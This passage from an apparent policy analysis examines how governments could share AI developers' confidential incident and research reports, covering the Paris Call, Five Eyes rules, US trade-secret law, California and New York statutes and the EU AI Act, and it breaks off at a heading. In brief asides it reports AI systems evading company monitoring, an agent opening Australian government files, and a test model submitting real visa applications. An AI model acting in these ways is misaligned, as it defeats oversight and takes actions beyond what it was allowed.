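Accounts of who signed differ, but the lists from the Élysée and the Canadian prime minister's office name the same six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, gives the Élysée's list, and Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the Canadian one. The Canadian list also includes ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The civil-society signatories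 were LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the Élysée's six governments and omits Sakana AI. Its nine governments are the ones whose leaders took part in the meeting, so the Dutch government may have counted participants as signatories. Global News also named Japan as an initial supporter, and the declaration remains open to new signatories. The Élysée's six is the safest count of governments that signed on the day, because France was the host and Canada's list matches.

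Only two of those six, Canada and France, belong to the Network in their own right. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Of the five companies with CAISI agreements, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and xAI are not on the list of signatories. A government that wanted to learn about Google's models would gain little from the Paris Call for now.

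The signatories commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning. They also "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" (control incidents presumably being those in which an AI system escapes its operators' control) and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". Those signals could include much of a development report, such as a finding that people no longer review most of what a company's research agents produce. But recognising the value of sharing this information is weaker than promising to share it, and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

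The Paris Call sets no deadline, so OpenAI could argue that its notice to Australia in the Medicare case was "timely". It also does not require a government that is notified first to warn the country affected.

Elsewhere, developers accept firmer language, committing to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository for them. They acknowledge the Network's role in making evaluation methods and results more comparable, but don't mention the Network in the passage on early warnings. They seem to see it much as its members do, as a place to work on measurement.

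### Whether it matters that nothing is enforceable

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the Call's contents, but argued that it would fail without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards had failed before. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also questioned how effective the commitments could be without the United States and China. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

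Macron had already stressed that everyone at the meeting, companies included, had made commitments. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the French presidency described the declaration as the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. That claim needs some care because the declaration itself cites the Frontier Safety Commitments that AI companies made at Seoul in 2024. Those commitments were also voluntary, which gives Martin-Bariteau another reason to ask what a second round will change.

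Wong had already made a better argument for starting without sanctions, which is that a small pilot lets countries learn what works and what is difficult in practice, and build confidence, before they consider a wider framework. Governments that have never exchanged incident reports probably don't know enough to write a good binding rule about exchanging them. Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 may be an opportunity to take the next step, since Libnanews reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants AI to be prominent in it.

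A company could ignore the Paris Call without legal penalty, as critics point out. This may be tolerable for incidents at first, because victims often have their own evidence and a company that stays silent risks exposure. It is a more serious weakness for information about internal research, which outsiders are unlikely to discover.

But enforcement alone would not solve that problem. The Call for Control has no rules on confidentiality, and the only confidential channels that governments promise in the Paris Call are for whistleblowers. If a law required OpenAI to send its development reports to every signatory on those terms, OpenAI would have a strong incentive to include as little as possible.

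## Could Five Eyes channels carry the reports?

Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, has detailed rules for protecting secrets that one government gives another. The Network and the Paris Call have published nothing comparable. The US government could share a development report under the Five Eyes rules, but it would probably have to classify part of the report first, and some of the people best able to assess the report might then be unable to read it.

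No development report is publicly known to have been shared through Five Eyes channels. The public evidence covers how the partners share intelligence and what they have jointly said about cyber defence and model access.

### The agreements behind the partnership

Britain and the United States signed the UKUSA agreement in March 1946. According to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), it was still the foundation of their cooperation on signals intelligence, which comes largely from intercepted communications. Later arrangements brought in Australia, Canada and New Zealand.

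Under a revised text in NSA's *Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955), the US and British agencies were to send each other their intercepts and analysis continuously, without waiting for a request. An agency could withhold a method or technique, but it had to describe what it was withholding to the other agency well enough to convey its significance. A similar rule would be useful for development reports, because an ally that received only part of a report would know what kind of information was missing.

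That version of the UKUSA agreement would not cover a development report, because it applied to foreign communications that the agencies collected, whereas OpenAI would write its report and hand it over. The current text may be broader, but it was still secret when Privacy International published *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018).

The US–UK General Security Agreement of 1961 is a better fit. It covers official information that either government has classified and gives the other through government channels. The recipient must protect the information about as well as the sender does, use it only for the purpose given, and respect private rights in it, including trade secrets. The two governments therefore foresaw that a classified document might contain a company's property. Privacy International obtained the agreement through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The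 governments seem to have amended it at least twice in the 1980s, and today's terms may differ.

The recipient also needs the sender's approval before releasing the information to a third government, a form of originator control known as the third-party rule. If the United States released a report to the United Kingdom, the UK could not give it to Japan without US approval, and probably could not give it to Canada either. The 1950s UKUSA text did not treat Commonwealth countries as third parties, but the published passages of the 1961 agreement make no such exception. Outside signals intelligence, information released to one Five Eyes member may therefore not be automatically available to the others.

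### How one report would get from OpenAI to London

Suppose OpenAI tells CAISI in confidence that a model it uses internally can break into a common type of email server, and describes the training method behind this ability. CAISI wants Britain to know before OpenAI releases the model.

#### Deciding whether to classify it

A US official would first have to decide whether the information can be classified. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows classification only if the information falls into a listed category and the official can identify or describe the damage that a leak could do to national security. The information must also be "owned by, produced by or for, or … under the control of" the US government.

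That last condition is difficult to meet because OpenAI wrote the report and owns it. If OpenAI wrote it under a government contract, officials could argue that it was produced for the government. If OpenAI volunteered it, they would have to argue that the government controls it. CAISI holds a copy and can decide which officials read it, which supports that argument, but an agreement that let OpenAI choose the readers would weaken it.

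The safer course is for a US agency to write its own assessment and classify that, since the government would clearly have produced it. OpenAI's original report would remain a confidential business document, subject to trade secret law.

The finding about email servers could fit the category for vulnerabilities of systems relating to national security, and the training method could fit the one for scientific and technological matters. But officials are not allowed to classify information to restrain competition or to spare an organisation embarrassment, so OpenAI could not have its method classified merely to keep it from Google. Officials must also leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it.

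CAISI's staff may also lack the authority to classify their own work. They would then have to refer it to an agency that has it, which gets 30 days to decide, a long time if the warning is urgent.

#### Clearing it for release

US intelligence agencies have a standard procedure for sharing classified intelligence with foreign governments, set out in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*. The Federation of American Scientists' *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence* (2015) dates the directive to March 2013. CAISI is not an intelligence agency, so the directive would apply only if an intelligence agency, such as NSA, produced the assessment or included it in its own reporting. A classified CAISI paper could still go to Britain under the executive order, but without the directive's procedure and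 deadlines.

If NSA wrote the assessment, one of its foreign disclosure officers would check that sharing it was consistent with US policy, that the United States would get an identifiable benefit, and that the recipient would not be careless with it. The officer could then disclose the assessment, which means showing it to British officials without letting them keep a copy, or release it, which means giving them a copy. OpenAI would have less to fear from disclosure, because British officials could read the assessment in Washington and no copy would go to London.

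NSA would record its decision in markings on the document. "REL TO", followed by a list of countries, means holders may release the document to those countries. "RELIDO" lets a disclosure officer at another US agency decide on release without asking NSA. Because markings can apply to single paragraphs, NSA could clear the finding about email servers and withhold the training method.

If NSA required other agencies to ask permission, it would normally have to answer a routine request within seven working days and justify any refusal in writing. The agency that asked could then propose different wording.

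The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* could make the reports harder to share. Agencies may not share non-public intelligence about a "US person" unless their rules on collecting and passing on such information allow it. If that term covers a company like OpenAI, the disclosure officer would need legal advice before sending anything that identified the company.

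Agencies also generally need the director of national intelligence's approval to give an ally intelligence about the ally's own country, unless the ally helped produce it or asked for it. In the Medicare case, if NSA had learned that an OpenAI agent had opened Australian government files, this rule might have made it harder to share that with Australia. A separate emergency procedure exists, but a good channel for incident notices shouldn't have to depend on it.

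#### Using it in Britain

GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, would be a natural recipient. It could use the assessment only for the purpose NSA had stated. If that purpose was to defend British networks, ministers would have to ask permission before using it to draft an AI bill. GCHQ could show the assessment to AISI, since that would not count as sending it to a third government, but AISI's readers would need the right security clearance and a reason to see it.

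By this point, NSA has replaced OpenAI as the originator. Originator control therefore protects NSA's right to decide who else sees the assessment, and the directive reserves release decisions for government officials. OpenAI would have no veto under these rules and might never learn that Britain had the information. Its main protection would be any conditions it had agreed with CAISI at the outset.

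### What the five countries have done on AI so far

In June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned business leaders that frontier models would transform cyberattack and defence within months rather than years. They advised companies to limit outside access to their systems, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported software and rehearse for breaches.

The agency heads' joint public warning does not refer to confidential reports from AI developers. It does call their sharing of cyber threat information critical to collective security, which suggests that a channel for urgent technical warnings already exists. Their forecast may also rest on evidence that they shared but did not publish, though each agency could have reached the same view independently. For example, the agency in New Zealand, one of the smaller partners, had access to frontier models and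 was working directly with their providers, according to NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*.

Security ministers from the five countries met in Sydney that August. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026) records that they discussed which characteristics of an AI model might call for extra government scrutiny, and shared lessons from national exercises. They also promised to work with industry on timely access to frontier models. The ministers announced neither an agreed list of these characteristics nor an exchange of reports. Such a list would help the first recipient of a development report decide which parts an ally needs quickly.

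When Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026, they promised "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", the clearest reference to a confidential channel. The UK government's announcement separately provides for regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, so the two governments apparently expect most technical discussion to take place outside those channels.

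They did not say which channels they meant. Signals-intelligence agencies, cyber agencies and security ministries all cooperate within Five Eyes, and they have different rules and different readers. They also did not define "sensitive reporting". It could mean intelligence about a hostile state's use of AI, a notice that an AI agent had broken into a ministry, or a developer's account of its research. The first would be ordinary Five Eyes business and would need no help from a developer.

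The announcement also leaves open whether AISI and Canada's AI safety institute would receive the material, and whether a developer would have to agree before its information was shared. Britain, like Australia, could pass on what it got from an American agency or company only on that source's terms.

By comparison, Britain's statement with Norway a month later mentioned no channel for sensitive reporting. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers agreed to explore exchanging knowledge of advanced AI's capabilities and risks, and named both countries' cyber agencies. Norway is a close ally and NATO member, so the difference may be due to the established arrangements of Five Eyes rather than any lack of trust.

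### Is it a good channel?

The main argument for using Five Eyes is that its members already have secure networks, officials trained to decide what to release, and decades of experience handling each other's secrets. A developer worried about theft by a hostile state should prefer these channels to an email between two AI institutes. The system can still leak, however. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took a large number of secret documents from it, including material belonging to America's partners.

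Trust between the partners may also be weakening. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) warned in September that American allies were reassessing their intelligence needs and moving towards greater autonomy. Allies that want to depend less on Washington for intelligence may also not want to depend on it for knowledge of AI.

Security clearance is the most immediate practical problem. The person best able to judge whether OpenAI's figures on automated research are sound may be an AISI engineer or an outside academic. If that person lacks clearance to read the report, Britain can make little use of it.

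The best option is for the US agency to write a summary for release to partners from the start. The summary might state that a model in internal use can break into a common email server and that the developer expects to release the model in eight weeks, and list the updates that would fix the weakness. It would leave out the training method. American rules already favour this approach. The executive order tells officials to put classified details in an annex or produce a version at the lowest possible classification whenever practicable, and the directive tells intelligence agencies to write reports that partners can receive.

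A summary works well for a warning like this one, but less well for figures on AI's share of research, because an ally could not use the summary to check them. The American author would also decide what to leave out, though a rule like the one in the UKUSA text would at least require the author to describe what was missing.

Developers have reason to worry about where their information ends up. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reported that Canada had announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. OpenAI might ask whether its research methods would be safe with a government funding a competitor. The 1961 agreement's limit on use addresses this concern between Britain and the United States. The 1950s UKUSA text also barred each side from giving intercepted information, without the other's consent, to anyone who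 would exploit it commercially. But a company cannot easily tell whether officials are keeping such promises.

US agencies could make this easier with little extra work, because the directive already requires them to keep records of what they release abroad. CAISI could promise to tell developers which governments had received their information, and for what purpose, unless doing so would expose an intelligence operation.

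The objection that safety information may be used for intelligence work is harder to answer. A description of how a model finds weaknesses in email servers can help people repair the servers or break into them, and agencies such as the NSA and GCHQ do both. A limit on use would help only if it specified a narrow purpose, such as "to repair British government systems", and if someone could check that the recipient had kept to it.

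Outside checks are weak because, according to Privacy International, governments have sometimes treated their own oversight bodies as third parties. A parliamentary committee might then need American consent to examine what GCHQ did with an American report. An explicit exception for oversight bodies would remove that obstacle.

Incident reports could also identify people, such as a user whom a developer suspects of misusing its model. Privacy International cites the case of Maher Arar. Canada produced inaccurate intelligence about him that later reached the United States, and American officials detained him and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. A summary for an ally should normally leave out users' names.

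Finally, the channel leaves out Japan, South Korea, the EU and the Network's other members outside Five Eyes. The American directive could still allow release to them, because it covers any foreign government and international organisations of states. If NSA had written a summary for Britain, it could clear the same text for Japan after checking that Japan would protect it. But Japan would have to wait for a separate American decision, and Britain could not speed this up by forwarding its copy.

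The US government may not always receive information first. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reported that Britain was considering legislation to require companies to report serious AI incidents. Under such a law, a British agency could receive the reports first and control what it sent to the Americans. Clearance might then be less of a problem in the US, because the executive order allows US agencies, in some cases, to show information from a foreign government to people who need to know it but lack clearance.

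### What Clayton's two jobs could change

Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, is also director of national intelligence. As director, he makes the final decision when US intelligence agencies disagree about giving classified intelligence to an ally. He can also issue new guidance and approve releases that existing guidance does not cover.

He could use these powers to speed up sharing. For example, he could tell agencies to write a summary for the Five Eyes partners whenever they learn of a serious AI incident, and give advance approval for warnings about the recipient's own systems.

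Clayton's authority over foreign release covers only classified intelligence, though, and a report that OpenAI sends to the Force does not become intelligence just because he leads the Force. The Force's other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), and the Force reports to the president and his chief of staff. Unless an intelligence agency incorporated the report into its own work, whichever body held it would need another lawful way to share it.

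Clayton's position could also make companies more cautious. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* relayed a Washington Post report that US intelligence agencies had sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models. A developer comfortable telling CAISI about a weakness might say less if it thought the NSA would also read the report.

According to STL.News, the Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and the government's role. The Force could use that report to say when an allied government should hear about an incident, but Clayton can issue guidance to the intelligence agencies without waiting for the report.

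## When may a government pass on a developer's confidential report?

A government may pass on a developer's confidential report only if its own secrecy law allows it, and some laws are much more permissive than others. A US federal official who sends one to the British government without legal authority commits a crime. California lists the bodies that may receive incident reports, and the list includes no foreign governments. New York's law might allow the transfer, depending on how a court reads one undefined phrase. EU law has a clause for exchanges with foreign regulators, but Britain's AISI may not qualify.

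These laws govern information that officials hold, not model access, so they apply directly to development reports. But the federal law is much older than the AI industry, so applying it to an AI developer's report requires some inference.

Suppose Anthropic writes a quarterly summary of the risks of using its own models in its research. According to the summary, agents run experiments overnight, staff review a fifth of the results, and a test model twice got around the company's monitoring. If AISI wants to read the summary, its chances of getting it depend on who holds the copy: California's emergency office, CAISI, or the EU's AI Office.

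### The US Trade Secrets Act

If CAISI has the summary, the main obstacle is the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905). It forbids every officer and employee of the United States, and some people whom private companies have lent to federal agencies, to reveal what they learn in their work about a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or style of work "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". An official who breaks this law faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be removed from the job.

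The Act would almost certainly cover Anthropic's summary. Its terms "operations" and "style of work" are broad, and an account of how agents run a company's experiments fits both. Volunteering the summary makes no difference, because the Act covers anything officials learn in the course of their duties.

The Act applies whether CAISI shows AISI the document or hands over a copy. It also applies to the information itself, whichever document contains it. CAISI could put Anthropic's figures into its own assessment, which would help with classification, but its officials would still need legal authority to show those figures to AISI.

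The Act treats disclosure to an allied government like any other disclosure, so a CAISI official needs legal authority to brief AISI, just as they would to brief a newspaper.

A prosecution might still be difficult. According to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, archived guidance for prosecutors, the government must prove that the official knew that policy, regulation or law forbade the disclosure. An official who relied on written advice from the agency's lawyers would have a good defence. But the lawyers would be reluctant to give that advice unless they could name a law that authorised the disclosure.

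CAISI could probably share the summary with AISI if Anthropic gave written permission. It would be odd to treat the information as confidential from AISI after its owner had agreed to share it, and Anthropic would have no reason to complain.

### What counts as "authorized by law"

The leading case on the Trade Secrets Act arose when Chrysler, the carmaker, sued to stop the US government from releasing documents about one of its plants. As a government contractor, Chrysler had to give the government information about its workforce and its equal-opportunity programmes. In 1975 outsiders requested the plant's documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the Defense Logistics Agency, which held them, decided to release them.

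In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the government argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the Trade Secrets Act was aimed at leaks by individual employees and did not bind the heads of agencies. The Court disagreed. An agency head's approval does not by itself make a disclosure lawful, so CAISI could not rely on an instruction from the commerce secretary.

The government also pointed to a Labor Department regulation that provided for the release. The Court accepted that a regulation can authorise disclosure, but only if Congress gave the agency power to make it and the agency followed the procedure Congress laid down, which normally means publishing a proposal and letting people comment. The regulation must also be a substantive rule, meaning one that affects people's rights and obligations.

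The Labor Department's regulation failed because it rested on an executive order against job discrimination, and the statutes that might have supported the order were not concerned with releasing trade secrets. The department had also issued the regulation without the required notice and comment. The Court left it to the lower court to decide whether Chrysler's documents contained information that the Act protected.

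By this standard, neither the 2024 US–UK memorandum nor official guidance would authorise CAISI to share Anthropic's summary. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI model training (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). These practices might encourage a developer to report more, but they could not authorise an official to send the report abroad.

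An executive order is a harder case. In *Chrysler*, the Court found the link between the order and any power granted by Congress too weak. But the president has more independent authority over national security and foreign affairs than over hiring at private companies, so government lawyers could argue that an order to share AI warnings with allies needs less support from Congress. *Chrysler* does not settle that argument. It also matters for the Five Eyes route, because company information remains confidential when it is included in a classified assessment.

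A law that requires developers to file reports would not automatically allow the recipient to share them. In *Chrysler* the Court refused to treat a power to collect information as a power to disclose it to the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed quarterly filings, but its proposal names no foreign government as a recipient. If Congress enacted the proposal unchanged, the regulator would have no clear authority to brief Britain on the filings. The regulator might be able to create that authority by making a rule, because the Court did not require a specific grant of power from Congress, only one that a judge could conclude contemplated such a rule. Adding a sentence to the bill that authorizes sharing with allied governments would be much safer.

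This case concerned release to the public, but the wording of the Trade Secrets Act does not distinguish that from showing a report to an ally. A court might be more lenient if the ally has promised to protect the report, because the company loses less. An official who faces a possible prison sentence should not count on that leniency.

#### Could Anthropic stop the transfer?

The Trade Secrets Act gives companies no right to sue, so Anthropic would have to use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agency decisions, and argue that the disclosure was unlawful. Lawyers call such a case a "reverse" FOIA lawsuit when the company wants to prevent a release to the public.

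A company can ask a court to block a disclosure only if it finds out in time. The Defense Logistics Agency told Chrysler about the request, heard its objections and gave it five days' warning of the release. Chrysler sued on the last day and got a temporary order that blocked the release. If CAISI briefed AISI in confidence without telling Anthropic, the briefing would be over before Anthropic could ask a judge to stop it.

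### Why a freedom-of-information exemption is not a permission

Developers often ask for assurance that their reports will be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Exemption 4 of the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It lets CAISI refuse a journalist's request for Anthropic's summary.

Exemption 4 does not determine whether CAISI may send the summary to AISI. Chrysler argued that the exemption required an agency to keep its documents secret, but lost because FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold information without requiring them to. An agency also cannot use FOIA as its authority for releasing exempt material, because that material falls outside FOIA altogether.

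Claiming Exemption 4 may make foreign disclosure harder. The Department of Justice notes that the Trade Secrets Act covers the same sort of information. If CAISI tells a journalist that Anthropic's summary is confidential commercial information, it has more or less accepted that its officials need legal authority to share the summary with AISI.

An American exemption also does not protect a copy held in London, where British law would apply. Before sending the summary, a careful CAISI official would therefore want to know how AISI would answer a British request for it.

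### Research agreements and the Defense Production Act

Another federal secrecy rule may apply alongside the Trade Secrets Act. CAISI's agreements with developers concern testing and research, and 15 U.S.C. 3710a has its own secrecy rule for research agreements between companies and federal laboratories. CAISI's lawyers would need to establish whether Anthropic supplied the summary as part of the joint research or separately, and whether the rule has an exception like "authorized by law". If it has no such exception, even a properly made regulation might not be enough to allow sharing, and CAISI would need Anthropic's consent.

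The reporting duty that the Commerce Department introduced in January 2024 was based on a different statute, the Defense Production Act. President Biden had ordered it in 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the duty lasted about a year in practice.

Section 705(d) of the Act and the Trade Secrets Act both governed whether Commerce could have shown a filing to Britain during that year. The main question is whether section 705(d) let the president lift confidentiality in the interest of national defence. If it did, Congress had provided a possible legal route for sharing filings with allies, which a purely voluntary arrangement with CAISI would lack. Revoking the order ended the duty to report, but officials who read the filings still may not reveal what they learned, and the Trade Secrets Act sets no end date for that restriction.

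The Super Intelligence Force could recommend that any new reporting regime include a gateway for sharing reports with allies. Its head, Jay Clayton, wants a reporting process that helps companies and federal agencies identify harms and coordinate their responses, according to MeriTalk. That description covers only American agencies. If the Force also wants allies to learn about incidents, it should ask Congress to authorize the disclosure, because a voluntary process cannot provide that authority.

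### California

The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to companies that develop the largest AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of "catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule.

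A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's summary for California could therefore contain much less than a development report. If Anthropic had assessed the danger of a model evading the company's control, the summary would have to cover it, but it would not need to cover the share of research that AI does.

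The law lets the Office send reports of critical safety incidents and reports from whistleblowers to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, gives the same list of recipients for incident reports. None of these recipients is a foreign government. When a legislature names the permitted recipients, a court will usually infer that it meant to exclude all others, although the law does not expressly forbid sending an incident report to London.

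The law controls the summaries of internal use more tightly. It does not provide for sending them to anyone, and it requires the Office to take "all necessary precautions" to restrict them to personnel with a specific need to know. An AISI analyst may well have such a need, but "personnel" most naturally means the Office's own staff. The Office would therefore not send Anthropic's summary to AISI, and on this wording it might not send it to CAISI either.

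The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. As with FOIA, the exemption lets the Office refuse a request for them but does not give it the power to share them. From January 2027, the Office must also write an annual report with anonymised information about incidents. An ally could learn from that report if it becomes public, but the report need not cover internal use.

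### New York

New York's RAISE Act is more promising for allies. The state signed the final version into law in March 2026, and it assigns a new office in the Department of Financial Services to receive reports, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

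The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that set out the final wording, lets the office send incident reports and summaries of internal use to "other governmental entities". The office decides when to do so and may consider an incident's severity, whether the risk continues and whether it needs to coordinate with other agencies "or other entities".

The bill does not define "governmental entities". AISI is part of a government, so the ordinary meaning of the words would include it. The final version brought New York's law closer to California's in several respects but did not limit recipients to the state and federal bodies on California's list. A lawyer for the office could therefore argue that New York's legislators wanted a broader power.

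However, a later sentence in the same paragraph of the bill says that New York's public records law does not apply to any report the office sends to another governmental entity. This exemption is useful for a New York agency but has no effect for a recipient in London, so the drafters were probably thinking of domestic bodies. The federal government might also object if a state financial regulator began exchanging security information with a foreign government. It is therefore unclear whether the office could send reports to AISI.

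The office could resolve this without new legislation, because it has power to make rules to implement the law. It could define "governmental entities" to include or exclude allied AI institutes. If it included them, a developer would want it to add conditions. California's office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and national security before it sends a report, while New York's "may consider" them.

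The bill also seems to contain a drafting mistake. Its general exemption from public records requests covers assessments of internal use made under section 1421, but the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. A journalist could argue that the exemption does not cover summaries that stay in the office. A court might well reject such a technical argument, but an ally or developer relying on secrecy would want the legislature to correct the mistake.

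### What counts as an incident in the two states

Even under a generous reading of these laws, AISI would hear of few incidents, because both states define a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers a model escaping control or the theft of model weights if either causes death or bodily injury, and it covers harm from a catastrophic risk. An incident without actual harm counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

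Based on the public facts, the OpenAI agent that opened Australia's Medicare files probably did none of these things, and neither did Anthropic's test model when it submitted visa applications. According to Hoefer, that model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, so the model found the real one on the State Department's website. Allies would want to know about both cases, but a developer would probably not have to report either case to California or New York as a critical safety incident.

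A developer must report a qualifying incident to New York within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has happened. California's deadline is 15 days. Both states also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the wording does not clearly exclude a foreign authority. If Anthropic discovered that one of its agents was about to disable a hospital in Manchester, it would have good reason to read that duty as including the British police.

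### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office oversees the most capable models. If it held Anthropic's summary, it could look to Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act, which deals specifically with foreign regulators. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" (countries outside the EU).

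A government may pass on a developer's confidential report where this is necessary and where it has a confidentiality arrangement with the recipient that guarantees adequate protection. The exchange must also comply with relevant international and trade agreements.

AISI may not count as a regulatory authority, since it cannot compel companies to hand over their models. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of digital products, has a similar clause that refers to "relevant authorities", according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. AISI would fit that description more easily. The difference in wording may be accidental, but Anthropic's lawyers could use it to oppose a transfer. The AI Office might be able to send the summary to a British regulator instead, but AISI would then see only what that regulator was allowed to show it.

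Article 78(5) also requires a confidentiality arrangement, so before sending anything, the AI Office would have to identify one with Britain that covers this kind of information. Common membership of the Network would not obviously meet this condition, since the Network's public accounts describe no rules for confidential material. If a suitable arrangement exists, the AI Office could send the summary to a British regulator. Otherwise, Article 78(5) does not permit the transfer, even if the summary would be useful to Britain.

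Information about urgent incidents may be easier to share. Under Article 78(4), the Act's confidentiality rules do not affect the rights and duties of the Commission and member states to exchange information and spread warnings, including in cross-border cooperation. But this provision only preserves existing rights, so the AI Office would still need to find a right to warn Britain elsewhere in EU law.

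Even where the law permits an exchange, the AI Office would have to be careful about what it sent. *Recital 167*, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, calls on everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and national security interests. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, so the office should work from the current consolidated text.

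### If Britain held the summary

Once the British government had the summary, the Australian or Canadian government might ask AISI for it. A British official would then have to consider the duty of confidence, freedom-of-information law and section 3 of the Official Secrets Act 1989 separately, because an answer under one does not settle the others.

AISI would first need to consider its duty of confidence to Anthropic and check whether sending the summary to Canberra would break the terms on which it received it. The Official Secrets Act could matter more if CAISI or the AI Office had supplied the copy, because the official would be passing on information Britain received from a foreign government or international body. Whether that was an offence would depend on the official's authority to disclose it and on the other conditions in section 3 of the Act.

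Freedom-of-information exemptions concern requests from the public. If the British exemptions work like the American ones, they would let AISI refuse a journalist's request but would not entitle it to send the summary to the Australian government. An AISI official could share the summary much more safely with written permission from both Anthropic and the government that supplied the copy.

### What AISI could get from each holder

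Lacking the power to share a report amounts to a prohibition under some laws but not others. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime to disclose protected information without legal authorisation. In New York, if "governmental entities" turned out not to include AISI, the office would merely have exceeded its powers by sending the summary. The RAISE Act's fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to developers that break its rules, not to officials who share too much.

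| Holder | Summary of internal use | Incident report | Does the law forbid sharing, or fail to authorise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Barred | Not permitted directly; permitted to the federal government | Restricts access to the summary; leaves foreign governments off the list for incident reports |
| New York's new office, from January 2027 | Unclear | Unclear | Authorises sharing with "other governmental entities", which may not include foreign ones |
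| CAISI | Probably permitted with consent; otherwise barred unless a statute or valid regulation authorises it | The same, if the report contains protected company information | Forbids it, with criminal penalties |
| EU AI Office | Unclear; permitted to a regulator under a suitable confidentiality arrangement | The same, unless a separate right to issue warnings applies | Authorises it only under the conditions in Article 78(5) |

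AISI could not avoid these limits by having one holder pass the document to another. For example, California may send an incident report to CAISI, but the Trade Secrets Act would then apply to the company information in it, and CAISI would need its own authority to forward that information to AISI.

AISI could still ask Anthropic for a copy directly. These secrecy laws restrict what officials do with a company's information. They do not stop the company from giving its own summary to another government, although export controls might. If Anthropic refused, AISI would at least know the company objected, and CAISI would have to decide whether the need was urgent enough to look for legal authority to share the summary without the company's consent.

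## Can Washington stop a developer from sharing with an ally?

The US government could probably stop a developer from sending an ally a written account of its research methods. It would likely need a special order, because no export control category now specifically covers such accounts. In June 2026 the government used such an order to cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers, without issuing an order. Both episodes concerned access to models, and no order or request about a development report is publicly known.

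### What counts as an export

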